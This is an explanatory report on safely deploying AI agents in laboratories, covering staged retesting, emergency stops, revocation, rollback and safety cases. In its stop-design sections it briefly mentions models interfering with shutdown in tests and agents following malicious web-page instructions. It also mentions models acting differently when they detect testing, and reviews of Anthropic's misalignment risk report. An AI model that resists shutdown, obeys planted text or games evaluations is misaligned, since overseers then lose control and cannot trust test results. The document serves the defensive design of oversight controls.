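In a small sample from the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals Doctronic's AI recommended (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). That rate would have failed Legion's 98% requirement, but State of Utah slides on the early data report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If two careful physicians disagree about 9% of renewals, even an excellent AI would struggle to reach 98%. Regulators should measure how often physicians disagree before choosing a pass mark.

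Utah is drafting a law on clinical AI for its 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The review in Nolla's first stage could meet that definition. The reviews in its later stages happen too late to meet it, but they can still detect a pattern of errors and stop the pilot.

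### After a model update

Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that applies only to the version of the agent that passed the tests. This is a good default, but it doesn't mean that every change should send the agent back to the beginning. The laboratory can return to the earliest stage whose results the change could have affected, and then repeat the later ones:

| Change | Earliest stage to repeat |
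|---|---|
| New model version | Recorded data |
| New tool or instructions in the harness | Simulation |
| New robot driver | Real software with a simulated plant |
| New pipette tips | Real hardware with harmless materials |
| First night without a technician | Supervised use |

Changing the model means returning to an earlier trial stage than other changes do, because a new model may interpret readings differently as well as choose different actions. Retesting is needed even if the developer reports a higher score, because a model that is better overall can be worse in some settings, as Claude Opus 5.5 was with pasted text. Earlier checks of things the model can't affect, such as the balance's accuracy, remain valid.

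The laboratory can save some effort by running the old and new versions on the same tasks. Every failure of the new version is either one the old version would also have had or a new one, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of new failures

Suppose the old version had 3,000 clean runs, which bounds its failure rate at 0.1%. If the new version completes 300 matched tasks without a new failure, the rate of new failures is bounded at 1%. The total is about 1.1%, so a short retest isn't enough to keep the old claim of at most one failure in 1,000. Confidence in the total is also slightly lower, at least 90%, because either bound could be wrong.

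The new version can repeat the early stages while the old one keeps working. If the developer withdraws the old version first, the laboratory can limit the new one to proposing orders and working with simulated plates until it has completed those stages.

None of this works if the laboratory doesn't know that the model has changed. It should request a fixed version where the developer offers one, and record the version with every run. Utah's pilot agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires all parties to sign any change to the company's proposal, which includes its safety protocol. That covers a model update only if the proposal specifies the model version.

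## Emergency stops, revocation and recovery

The stopping rule in a staged trial works only if the laboratory can carry it out. If the robot's arm touches something unexpected and a technician presses the emergency stop button, the arm halts, but any order the agent has open with a supplier and any courier already on the way are unaffected. If the technician ends the agent's program instead, purchasing may stop while the robot works through the commands it has already received.

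Any stop should leave the system in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing further harm. A laboratory has several ways to stop an agent or undo its work, and each leaves something behind:

| Measure | What it does | In the buffer task | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person overrides normal control to halt a hazardous machine or process | A technician presses the button as the arm nears a colleague's hand | A half-filled plate and an open order |
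| Protective stop | A safeguard halts the machine automatically | Someone opens the robot's cover | A program that can resume at the next well |
| Pause | Work halts with the intention of continuing | The manager holds the order to check the budget | Valid keys and an ageing plan |
| Cancellation | Someone tells whoever is doing a task to end it | The laboratory tells the purchasing agent to stop looking | Anything the agent has already bought |
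| Revocation | Someone withdraws a permission | The laboratory disables the purchasing key | Orders the supplier has already accepted |
| Rollback | A system returns to an earlier state | The laboratory restores yesterday's stock list | Effects outside that system |
| Compensation | A new action offsets an old one | The supplier takes the bottle back and refunds it | A charge, a refund and perhaps a delivery fee |

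A cancellation works only if the agent or person doing the work stops, whereas a revocation is enforced by the service that checks the key. If the purchasing agent ignores a cancellation, it can still buy the bottle, but not with a card that the bank has blocked.

A plan can become wrong during a pause, for example because water evaporates from open wells while the robot waits. The agent should therefore repeat its checks before continuing.

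### Stop categories for machines

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) specifies how an emergency stop must behave. A single human action must trigger it. It must work at all times and override every other operation, without interfering with protective functions such as fire suppression. The stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and resetting must not restart the machine.

Agents make the reset rule harder to satisfy in practice. If a harness retries a failed "start run" command every ten seconds, the robot could start moving within seconds of the reset, even though the reset itself did not start it. The laboratory can prevent this by requiring a person at the robot to press a separate start button after every emergency stop.

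A companion standard on electrical equipment, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three categories of stop. Schneider Electric gives the wording for categories 0 and 1, and JVL's *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*, a motor manual that quotes the European edition, gives it for category 2:

| Category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine's motors lose power immediately | Yes |
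| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, and then lose power | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep their power | No |

A risk assessment determines which category suits a machine. Category 0 is the simplest because it doesn't need a working controller. But a sudden halt may spill an open plate the robot is carrying, and an arm without a brake can sag under its own weight. Category 1 slows the arm smoothly but relies on the controller during the stop, so engineers can add a timer that cuts the power after, say, half a second, even if the arm is still moving.

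A category 2 stop is useful when work will soon continue, such as while a technician replaces a box of pipette tips. It is unsuitable for an emergency because the arm still has power and a fault could set it moving again. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, treats emergency, protective and normal stops as separate functions. The standard also includes a monitored standstill, in which a safety function checks that a robot stays still.

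None of these stops replaces guards and interlocks. ISO 13850 calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and forbids using it as a substitute for other safeguards. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second reaches a hand 30 centimetres away in 0.6 seconds, too little time for someone to notice the danger and press a button. Under the standard, an emergency stop also doesn't count as protection against an unexpected start, so a technician should disconnect the power supply and lock it off before reaching in to clear a jam.

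### A humanoid robot that loses power

A liquid handler stands still when it loses power, but a humanoid robot falls over. Suppose one is carrying the bottle of buffer across the laboratory when someone presses a category 0 emergency stop. As a rough model, treat the robot as a rigid, uniform rod of height L that tips over around its feet. Its potential energy turns into rotation, so

mgL/2 = ½ × (mL²/3) × ω²

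where m is its mass, g is gravity and ω is its rate of rotation when it lands. The top of the robot then hits the floor at

v = ωL = √(3gL)

If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall toppled over, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. A real robot's knees and hips would probably buckle, so its head might land more slowly. The calculation still shows why people need to stay at least the robot's own height away from it.

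Such a fall conflicts with two rules in ISO 13850. An emergency stop must not create additional hazards, and nobody should have to consider its effects before pressing the button. A technician who sees the robot about to crush someone's hand shouldn't have to work out where the robot will fall before stopping it.

A category 1 stop can address both problems if the robot kneels or sits before its motors lose power. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. A kneeling robot has a shorter distance to fall, but it can still trap someone beneath it on the way down.

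Kneeling requires working motors, sensors and balance software, and a failure in one of these may be the reason for the stop. If the robot can no longer balance, it will fall whichever stop category the engineers chose. They can reduce the harm with a lighter body, padding and a separate controller for kneeling, and the laboratory can keep people out of the area where the robot might land.

Safety standards for these robots are still in development. According to the ISO proposal for a new standard, the existing ones leave a gap. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lagged behind the technology.

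The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft, meaning experts are still reviewing the text. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean completion around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a European version that began in January 2026.

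Even when finished, the standard will not cover some laboratory uses. Its draft scope includes workplaces that restrict public access, but excludes hazards from loads such as acids. A humanoid carrying harmless buffer could therefore be within scope, but would need a further assessment to carry concentrated acid. A second part, on integrating these robots into particular applications, is still to come.

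*Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports on another new international standard, which tests how well walking robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. It tests performance, so a robot could pass and still fall dangerously when it loses power.

### A heated reaction that loses its cooling

Stopping everything can also be dangerous in chemistry. Suppose that after the buffer task, the laboratory lets its agent run a reaction that needs heat to start and then produces its own. A cooling system keeps the temperature steady. If an emergency stop cuts power to the whole bench, the cooling stops along with the heater and the robot's arm, but the reaction keeps producing heat.

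For example, one litre of a water-based mixture needs about 4,200 joules to warm by 1 °C. If the reaction releases 100 watts and the cooling stops, the temperature at first rises by

100/4,200 = 0.024 °C per second

or about 1.4 °C per minute. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C. If this one does, and no heat escapes, the first 10 °C takes about 5 minutes, the next 10 °C takes 2.5 minutes and the next takes 1.3 minutes. In reality, some heat would escape and the reaction would eventually use up its ingredients, but the mixture might boil or burst the flask before then.

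The emergency stop should therefore turn off the arm, the heater and the pump that adds ingredients, but leave the cooling and stirring on. ISO 13850 allows this. Each emergency stop normally covers the whole machine, but designers can divide the equipment into separate areas if stopping everything would create additional hazards, and they must then mark clearly what each button controls. The standard also notes that some auxiliary equipment may need to keep running, and that a machine may need a predetermined shutdown sequence.

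The cooling system may itself become a hazard, for instance if coolant leaks onto electrical equipment. The laboratory therefore needs a separate stop for it, with instructions for making the reaction safe. A power failure would also turn off the cooling, so the system needs backup power.

Redesigning the reaction may be better still. If the agent adds one ingredient slowly and it reacts almost at once, the reaction stops producing heat soon after the pump stops. The laboratory then has much less heat to remove, whatever caused the stop.

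### Stopping an agent in software

An agent that has been buying supplies all morning can leave a lot running when its model stops. A queue may hold an order for the afternoon, and a subagent, an agent that the first one started to do part of the work, may be negotiating with a supplier. The purchasing key still works, and the courier has already read the agent's message. The laboratory needs to reach each of these separately:

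| Step | What it reaches | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put any moving equipment into its safe state | The robot, through its own controller | The purchase |
| 2. Block new changes at the services, for instance by freezing the payment card | New payments from any program, including queued jobs | Orders the supplier has already accepted |
| 3. Revoke the agent's keys and any it passed on | Subagents and copied keys | Tokens that a service accepts until they expire |
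| 4. Turn off schedules and automatic restarts, and hold the queues | The afternoon order and any retries | Programs that are already running |
| 5. Save the logs and list of open tasks, then end the agent and its subagents | Any new decisions by the models | Work by outside agents and people |
| 6. Cancel delegated tasks and contact the people involved | The purchasing company and the courier | Goods already on the way |
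| 7. Check every service for changes, and check again later | Orders that arrived late | Whatever the laboratory still has to undo |

A script can carry out several steps almost at once, but the order matters if one of them is slow or fails. Blocking changes at the services first protects the laboratory even if it never finds all the subagents. Ending the agent first takes only a single command, but the harness may restart the agent automatically, and the only list of its subagents may be lost.

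The robot comes first because revoking its permissions partway through a movement could leave it holding an open plate. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that automation teams define approved exit states for robots that lose their authorization. To reach its exit state, a liquid handler might finish releasing the liquid in its tips, lift them clear and park the arm. Its controller must be able to do this without the agent's key.

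Revoking a token doesn't always take effect immediately. Some services check with the issuer on each request that the token is still valid. Others check only its signature and expiry time, so a one-hour token revoked after ten minutes may work for another 50 minutes. Shorter lifetimes reduce this delay, as does a gateway that checks every request against a current list of revoked tokens.

Cancelling a task delegated through A2A is even less certain, because the laboratory can't check that the remote agent has stopped. According to Zhu and Cai, MCP has moved long-running tasks from its core to an extension, so the laboratory should find out in advance whether its servers support the extension and how to cancel such a task. They also argue that permissions that outlast a single task need conditions for renewal, a way to revoke them, budget limits, checkpoints and audit records.

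A single check can miss an order that has not yet reached the supplier. The supplier could let the laboratory cancel the order's idempotency key, and then reject any later request with that key. Otherwise, the employee has to keep checking until no order could still arrive.

### Why a stop must not depend on the model

Typing "stop" into the conversation only asks the model to stop. The agent may not read the message until the current tool call ends, so a script that runs 96 dispensing commands might finish first. The model may also misunderstand the message, follow a malicious instruction from a web page instead, or have lost its connection to the harness. In some tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

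The laboratory can still ask the agent to stop, and can allow it a few seconds to respond if the situation isn't urgent, as long as the stop goes ahead when the time runs out, whether or not the agent has replied. An agent that cooperates can use those seconds to finish a well, return the pipette tip and report what it was doing, which makes recovery easier.

The agent should also have no control over the means of stopping it. If its account can edit the script that revokes its keys or turn the scheduler back on, a mistake by the agent could disable the stop. Singh and colleagues treat the means of intervention as a component of a test environment that is separate from the system under test. The laboratory can keep this separation after the tests by running the stop on a different machine, under an account the agent can't access.

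The stop needs its own tests, run while the agent is busy, because a test on an idle agent would reveal almost none of the problems in the table. The laboratory might trigger the stop when the robot has filled 40 wells, an order is in transit and a subagent is working, then check whether anything moves, makes a purchase or restarts during the next hour.

### Rollback and compensation

Once everything has stopped, the laboratory has to deal with what the agent already did. Rollback can restore a file or database exactly, but it also removes any legitimate changes made since the saved copy. If the agent corrupts the laboratory's stock list at noon and a technician restores the previous night's version, the list loses the morning's deliveries. The technician then has to enter them again, or undo only the agent's changes if the log is detailed enough.

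A rollback also can't undo effects outside the system it restores. Restoring the stock list doesn't return a bottle to the supplier, and restoring the agent's memory may erase its record of an order and lead it to place the order again.

Compensation can work across organizations, but it adds to the record instead of erasing it. Suppose the agent buys the wrong bottle of buffer for $48, plus $8 for delivery, and the supplier refunds only the bottle. The laboratory's statement shows a payment of $56 and a refund of $48. The laboratory is $8 worse off, someone has to pack the return, and the experiment is delayed until the correct buffer arrives.

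A series of actions is usually compensated for in reverse. If the agent ordered the bottle, booked a courier and told a colleague to expect a delivery on Friday, the laboratory would correct the message, cancel the courier and then cancel the order. This avoids leaving a courier with nothing to collect. A deadline can change the sequence. If the supplier ships at four o'clock and it is five to four, the laboratory would cancel the order first.

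Compensating actions can fail or happen twice, like any other action. A refund request needs an idempotency key, like the original order, so that it can be retried safely after a timeout. Someone else also needs the authority to send it, because the laboratory has just revoked the agent's keys. A person or a recovery program can do this safely with a separate key that can cancel orders and request refunds but can't buy anything.

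Dispensing into the plate cannot be rolled back, because nobody can remove 100 microlitres of buffer from a well that contained something else and recover the original contents. If the wells were empty, the technician can compensate by discarding the plate and filling another. If they held the last of a patient's samples, neither rollback nor compensation is possible, and the laboratory should have had stronger checks before the robot moved.

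### Response time

The time needed to stop an agent has four parts:

T = t_detect + t_decide + t_execute + t_settle

Stopping an agent has four stages. Detection lasts until a person or system notices the problem, and decision lasts until they choose to act. Execution is the time taken to issue the stop. Settling is the time that effects continue after the stop takes hold, such as while a robot arm brakes, a queue empties or a hot mixture cools.

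Suppose a faulty agent orders a $48 bottle every ten seconds. An alert goes out after 5 minutes, and the manager takes 10 minutes to decide what to do. Freezing the card takes 5 seconds, and pending payments continue for another minute. In those 965 seconds, the agent can buy 96 bottles for about $4,600. Freezing the card faster would save little time, because detection and decision take up 93% of the total. An automatic cap would reject the second order without waiting for an alert or the manager's decision.

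The same response can be fast enough in one environment and far too slow in another:

| Environment | Example of harm | Time available | What can act in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Repeated orders | Seconds | A cap enforced by the service |
| Website or desktop | A wrong order completed page by page | Perhaps a minute | A block on the final payment, or an attentive person |
| Other agents and people | A courier collects the wrong parcel | Hours | A phone call, if anyone notices |
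| Simulator | A request escapes to a real supplier | Seconds | A network block already in place |
| Robot | The arm hits a hand 30 centimetres away | 0.6 seconds | An automatic protective stop |

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, as in the earlier robot example, a protective stop halts the arm after about 12.5 centimetres, well short of the hand. ISO 10218-1 includes a method for measuring stopping times and distances, which a laboratory can use to make this comparison for its own robot.

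Detection is often the weakest part of an emergency stop outside the physical world. A delegated purchase may look normal until the parcel arrives, and Anthropic found some of its models' unintended actions only when it searched old transcripts. A stop that comes this late can limit further harm but can't prevent the original harm.

If the laboratory can't detect harm faster, it can slow the harm down. No one could realistically have intervened in the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's database, but a 48-hour delay before deletion gives people time to notice. Limiting orders to one per hour or slowing the robotic arm also gives them more time. These measures slow legitimate work too, so delays are best suited to actions that are rare and hard to undo.

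### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, suspended all its commercial freeway rides in November 2026. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), three of its cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere else it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo said the construction zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions.

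The suspension withdrew a permission from the whole fleet. Stopping every car where it was would have endangered the traffic behind any car in a freeway lane. The safe state for a car on a freeway is more likely to be off the next exit.

A fleet-wide stop makes sense when every machine runs similar software, since a fault in one probably exists in the others. If a laboratory runs one agent on ten liquid handlers and the agent misreads a label on one, the laboratory should suspend that task on all ten, even though the other nine have shown no problem. It could leave unrelated tasks running, much as Waymo's suspension applied only to freeways.

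Six days passed between the construction zone incident and the suspension. Waymo could apply the restriction across its markets on the same day as the ban, so most of the delay came before the stop. Such a delay may be reasonable for a rare fault that needs investigation, but it would be far too long if cars were entering construction zones every hour.

Deciding when to resume was the harder problem. This was the second halt to freeway rides in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The earlier one followed more than a dozen incidents in closed construction zones and led to a recall and a software update (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). The problem returned in November, which shows that these measures had not fully solved it.

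Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for driving into closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. California's restriction will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. Meanwhile, the company has continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which returns the cars to the supervised phase of a staged trial.

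## From separate checks to a case for deployment

A laboratory considering whether to let an agent buy buffer and fill plates on its own may already have records of test orders, a scoped key, the weights of 300 plates and a working stop button. None of these shows by itself that the agent is ready, so the laboratory also needs an argument that explains how they show it together.

Engineers call this a safety case, which Singh and colleagues define as a structured argument connecting claims to evidence. It starts with a claim about a specific use, such as "Until 31 March, this version of the agent may order one bottle a month from one supplier for at most $60, and fill plates on one covered robot. At most one plate in 100 will reach an experiment with the wrong volume." The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones, such as "no order can exceed $60", until evidence supports each one directly,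 such as a test in which the bank refused a $61 payment. Anyone who disagrees can then identify the step they think fails.

### Five premises that an agent's case needs

The laboratory has to deploy the configuration it tested. Koch recommends tying each piece of evidence to an exact version and listing the changes that would make it out of date, such as a new model, tool or policy. Not knowing whether something has changed isn't evidence that it stayed the same. But the laboratory can record only the versions it can identify. Delegation is the hardest case, because human contractors don't have versions and another company's agent may run on a different model today than it did last week.

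The tests also have to cover the conditions of use, and even a huge number of tests can all miss the same situation. Singh and colleagues describe a driving simulation that varies the weather extensively but never combines a hidden pedestrian with delayed braking. Coverage is hardest on live websites, where the supplier can redesign its checkout the day after the tests and an attacker can plant text that no tester anticipated. The laboratory can respond by restricting the agent's use, for instance by making it stop and ask whenever the checkout differs from the one tested.

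Checks can detect only the harms that somebody thought to define. For example, the technician's inspection shows that the right bottle arrived, but it doesn't reveal that the courier never got paid. The problem is again worst in delegation, where the harm may fall on someone who doesn't appear in any of the laboratory's records. The courier needs a way to complain, and the laboratory should treat complaints as evidence about the agent.

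The controls have to work when the model errs, and they may not if they depend on whatever has failed. Singh and colleagues give the example of a software stop command stuck in the same blocked queue as the robot's other messages. The problem is most serious on a desktop, where the agent may be able to open the settings or scripts meant to restrain it. Each control therefore needs its own evidence. For an emergency stop, this includes what triggered it, how quickly the relay responded, and what state the motors ended in with the machine under load.

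Finally, the remaining failures have to be bounded or recoverable. A laboratory can cap the cost of a bad order more easily than it can limit the damage to an irreplaceable sample, so this premise is weakest in physical work. The laboratory can still limit the loss by letting the agent handle, for example, plates of buffer but not patients' samples.

### The weakest-evidence rule

Singh and colleagues propose a rule for combining evidence of different strengths. A reviewer grades each kind of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The support for a deployment claim D is then at most

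L(D) = min e(d), over every d in Rel(D)

where e(d) is the grade for evidence of kind d, and Rel(D) contains every kind whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument. If the evidence is unclear, the reviewer counts it as absent.

One of their examples concerns agents that score well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two benchmarks with simulated websites and tools. These tests can provide strong evidence about what the agent did and whether others can reproduce it. But if nobody has tested whether permission limits would contain the agent on real accounts, the claim that it is safe to use there is unsupported. The results can still support the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the simulated tools. Running another 10,000 simulated tasks wouldn't supply the missing evidence, so the next step is to test the permission limits.

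Probability theory supports treating the lowest grade as a ceiling. If a case needs several premises and premise i holds with probability pᵢ, then

1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min pᵢ

If five premises each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is between 50% and 90%, or 59% if they are independent. Five moderately supported premises can therefore make a weak case. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that even strong grades throughout don't prove that the evidence is sufficient.

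The result also depends on which evidence the reviewer considers necessary, and an independent guard can change that. If an interlock cuts power to the robot whenever its cover opens, the claim that the arm won't hit a technician requires evidence about the switch, the stopping time and the brakes rather than evidence that the model recognizes people. If either of two controls would be enough, neither is necessary alone, so the reviewer should grade how well they work as a pair, taking into account any fault they share. But a reviewer can't drop a requirement just because its grade is inconvenient.

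### Justified delegation and dependability arguments

Zhu and Cai start with the evidence and ask how much authority it justifies, whereas the weakest-evidence rule is used to judge how well evidence supports a given claim. They define justified delegation as the largest class of tasks for which a system can demonstrate adequate competence, stay within its authorization, reveal its outcomes and side effects, and return to a safe state when assumptions fail. All four conditions must hold, so strength in one can't make up for failure in another. A highly capable agent may therefore deserve less authority than a simpler one if its actions are harder to verify.

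Zhu and Cai call this a heuristic and set no thresholds, so applying it takes judgment. The weakest-evidence rule has grades, but assigning them also takes judgment.

Conventional dependability arguments aim for a numerical bound on failures. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the target for the most critical systems is typically less than one failure in a billion uses. Testing alone can't establish this. Engineers would normally supplement it with a near-complete understanding of the system, but they don't have that for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely mainly on detecting the AI's errors before they cause a failure. They also try to make the remaining failures safe, as when a faulty train stops.

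They warn that a system can also fail when every component works as specified but the components interact unexpectedly. Grading the evidence for each component separately could miss such a failure.

### When an agent changes its route

Suppose the laboratory's agent orders buffer through the supplier's API. If the API fails, it uses the website, and if that fails too, it hires a contractor. The laboratory claims that each request will produce one correct bottle for at most $60. These grades are illustrative:

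| Necessary evidence | API | Website | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent bought | Strong: the supplier's record | Moderate: a confirmation page | Moderate: a receipt and the bottle |
| Spending stays within $60 | Strong: the supplier enforces the limit | Weak: the saved card has no such limit | Weak: only the written brief sets the limit |
| Tests resemble the real purchase | Strong: the same API with a test account | Moderate: a copy of the website | Absent: nobody has tested this contractor |
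| Support for the claim | Strong | Weak | Absent |

If the agent is free to use all three routes, the laboratory has no support for its claim about every request, even if the agent rarely hires anyone. A strong test result for the API doesn't cover the other two routes.

Switching from the API to the website can also leave the laboratory with two bottles. If the API times out after accepting the order, the agent may order again on the website, where the original request key has no effect. This can happen even when the API and website both work correctly, so the switch needs its own test, in which the first order arrives late.

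The simplest solution is to make the agent stop and ask when the API fails. If the laboratory wants to keep the other routes, it can give the agent a payment card that permits one charge of at most $60, and no other way to pay. This could strongly support the claim that the agent will spend no more than $60 on any route, but it wouldn't show that the contractor will deliver the right buffer.

A weaker claim may not need evidence about every route. If the API handles 95% of requests and gets 99% of those right, at least 94% of all requests will succeed even if all the others fail. The laboratory could then claim a 90% success rate without knowing anything about the contractor. It couldn't use the same reasoning to claim a limit on its losses, because a single bad contract might cost thousands of dollars.

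### The five environments compared

The first table adapts Zhu and Cai's comparison to the buffer task:

| Environment | Evidence of success | Hidden state | Main controls | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | The supplier's record | Internal rules and actual stock | Typed arguments, request keys, spending caps | Did the laboratory need this order? |
| Website or desktop | Account state, receipts, files | Planted text, other users, recent changes | Separate login, confirmation before payment | What else changed in the account? |
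| Other agents and people | The delivered item and an acceptance test | Competence, incentives, subcontractors | Written brief, limited budget, dispute route | Is "completed" true, and was the work lawful? |
| Simulator | The complete simulated state | Differences from the real laboratory | Isolation, varied conditions, matched real trials | Did the agent learn the task or exploit the simulator? |
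| Robot or laboratory | Independent measurements | Wear, contamination, people nearby | Interlocks, force and speed limits, expert supervision | Is the harm bounded if the model or an instrument is wrong? |

The second shows how four controls change between environments:

| Environment | Typed interface | Credential scoping | Staged trial | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | The server checks operations, units and ranges | A key for one supplier and product | Test account, then small orders | Freeze the card and revoke the key |
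| Website or desktop | Usually missing for clicks | An account with no other logins | Copied site, read-only use, then a filled basket | Block payment and end the session |
| Other agents and people | A structured brief that someone still has to interpret | A new, narrower key for each recipient | Jobs with known answers, then larger ones | Cancel the task and withhold payment |
| Simulator | The same commands as the real robot | Invented accounts only | Simulated plates before real ones | Cut the network connection and end the run |
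| Robot or laboratory | Limits in the driver or device | One device, plate and time slot | Dyed water, then supervised work | Halt the motors and keep any essential cooling on |

A control can have the same name in every environment but differ greatly in strength. The laboratory can cut power to its own robot, but it can only ask an outside contractor to stop. A safety case therefore needs to specify the mechanism and who can operate it, not just that the agent has an emergency stop.

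### Limits outside the model or trust in the model

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of safety cases that differ in how much they rely on the AI itself. At one end, the case would hold even if the model behaved badly, because outside limits prevent the harm. At the other, the case depends on how the model tends to behave in the situations it encounters.

Outside limits are easier to test, and they can still work after a change of model. But as with the robot's override controller, someone has to define the harm in advance. An agent that edits a company's software could also do damage through changes it is allowed to make. A model with good dispositions might avoid harms that nobody wrote a rule for, but it is hard to show that a model has such dispositions, since it may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested.

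A third kind of argument is that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines all three in its case about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

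METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

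The conclusion can therefore be right even if much of the argument for it is weak. It can also become outdated quickly, because a more capable model could remove its main support. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, shows how soon that might happen. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

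The October review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas METR had extensive access to other non-public data for the November review. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. External review of such reports is recent. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released the company's first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice, together with a METR review. They judged the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

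For the buffer task, the laboratory can base most of its case on spending caps, interlocks and measurements. If it later lets the agent choose the experiments, it will have to place more trust in the model's judgment, and it should state this in the case. It should also list any capability the model must lack for the case to hold, and treat the case as expired when a new model has that capability.

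### Law and official guidance

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by the risk they pose, so calling a system an "agent" doesn't determine which duties apply. An agent that screens job applicants could be high-risk, for example, while one that only orders buffer probably isn't. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and these are the main dates as of December:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the Act and new transparency rules began |
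| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in certain products that other EU safety laws cover |

The August 2026 date comes from EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), and the two later dates come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the law takes full effect in 2028.

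Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the amendment took machinery and its AI safety components out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. As adopted in 2023, that regulation is due to replace an older directive in January 2027, so its general requirements are due to apply before the AI-specific ones exist.

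Ståhl and Romani, who oppose the change, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person and doesn't brake. The driver has no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't replace legal protection. A laboratory buying an AI-controlled robot arm can ask for such records in its contract, whether or not the law requires them.

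The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and organizes the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Singh and colleagues list the records the framework calls for, such as a risk register, a measurement plan and monitoring results. These can all go into a safety case, but a complete set of documents doesn't show that the robot dispenses the right volume. NIST's separate work on testing and evaluation deals more directly with whether a measurement supports the intended conclusion.

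Guidance from Singapore's public sector is more specific to agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a framework developed partly at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. It is a research proposal, not a legal requirement. An organization lists what its agent can do, such as making payments or running code, and links each ability to specific ways it could fail, the resulting harms and the controls against them. The framework makes the most critical controls mandatory. Khoo and colleagues try to fill a gap they see in the AI Act and NIST's framework, which set out principles without examining specific technical measures. They expect significant risk to remain even after an organization has put several controls in place, so the organization still has to decide whether that risk is acceptable for its intended use.
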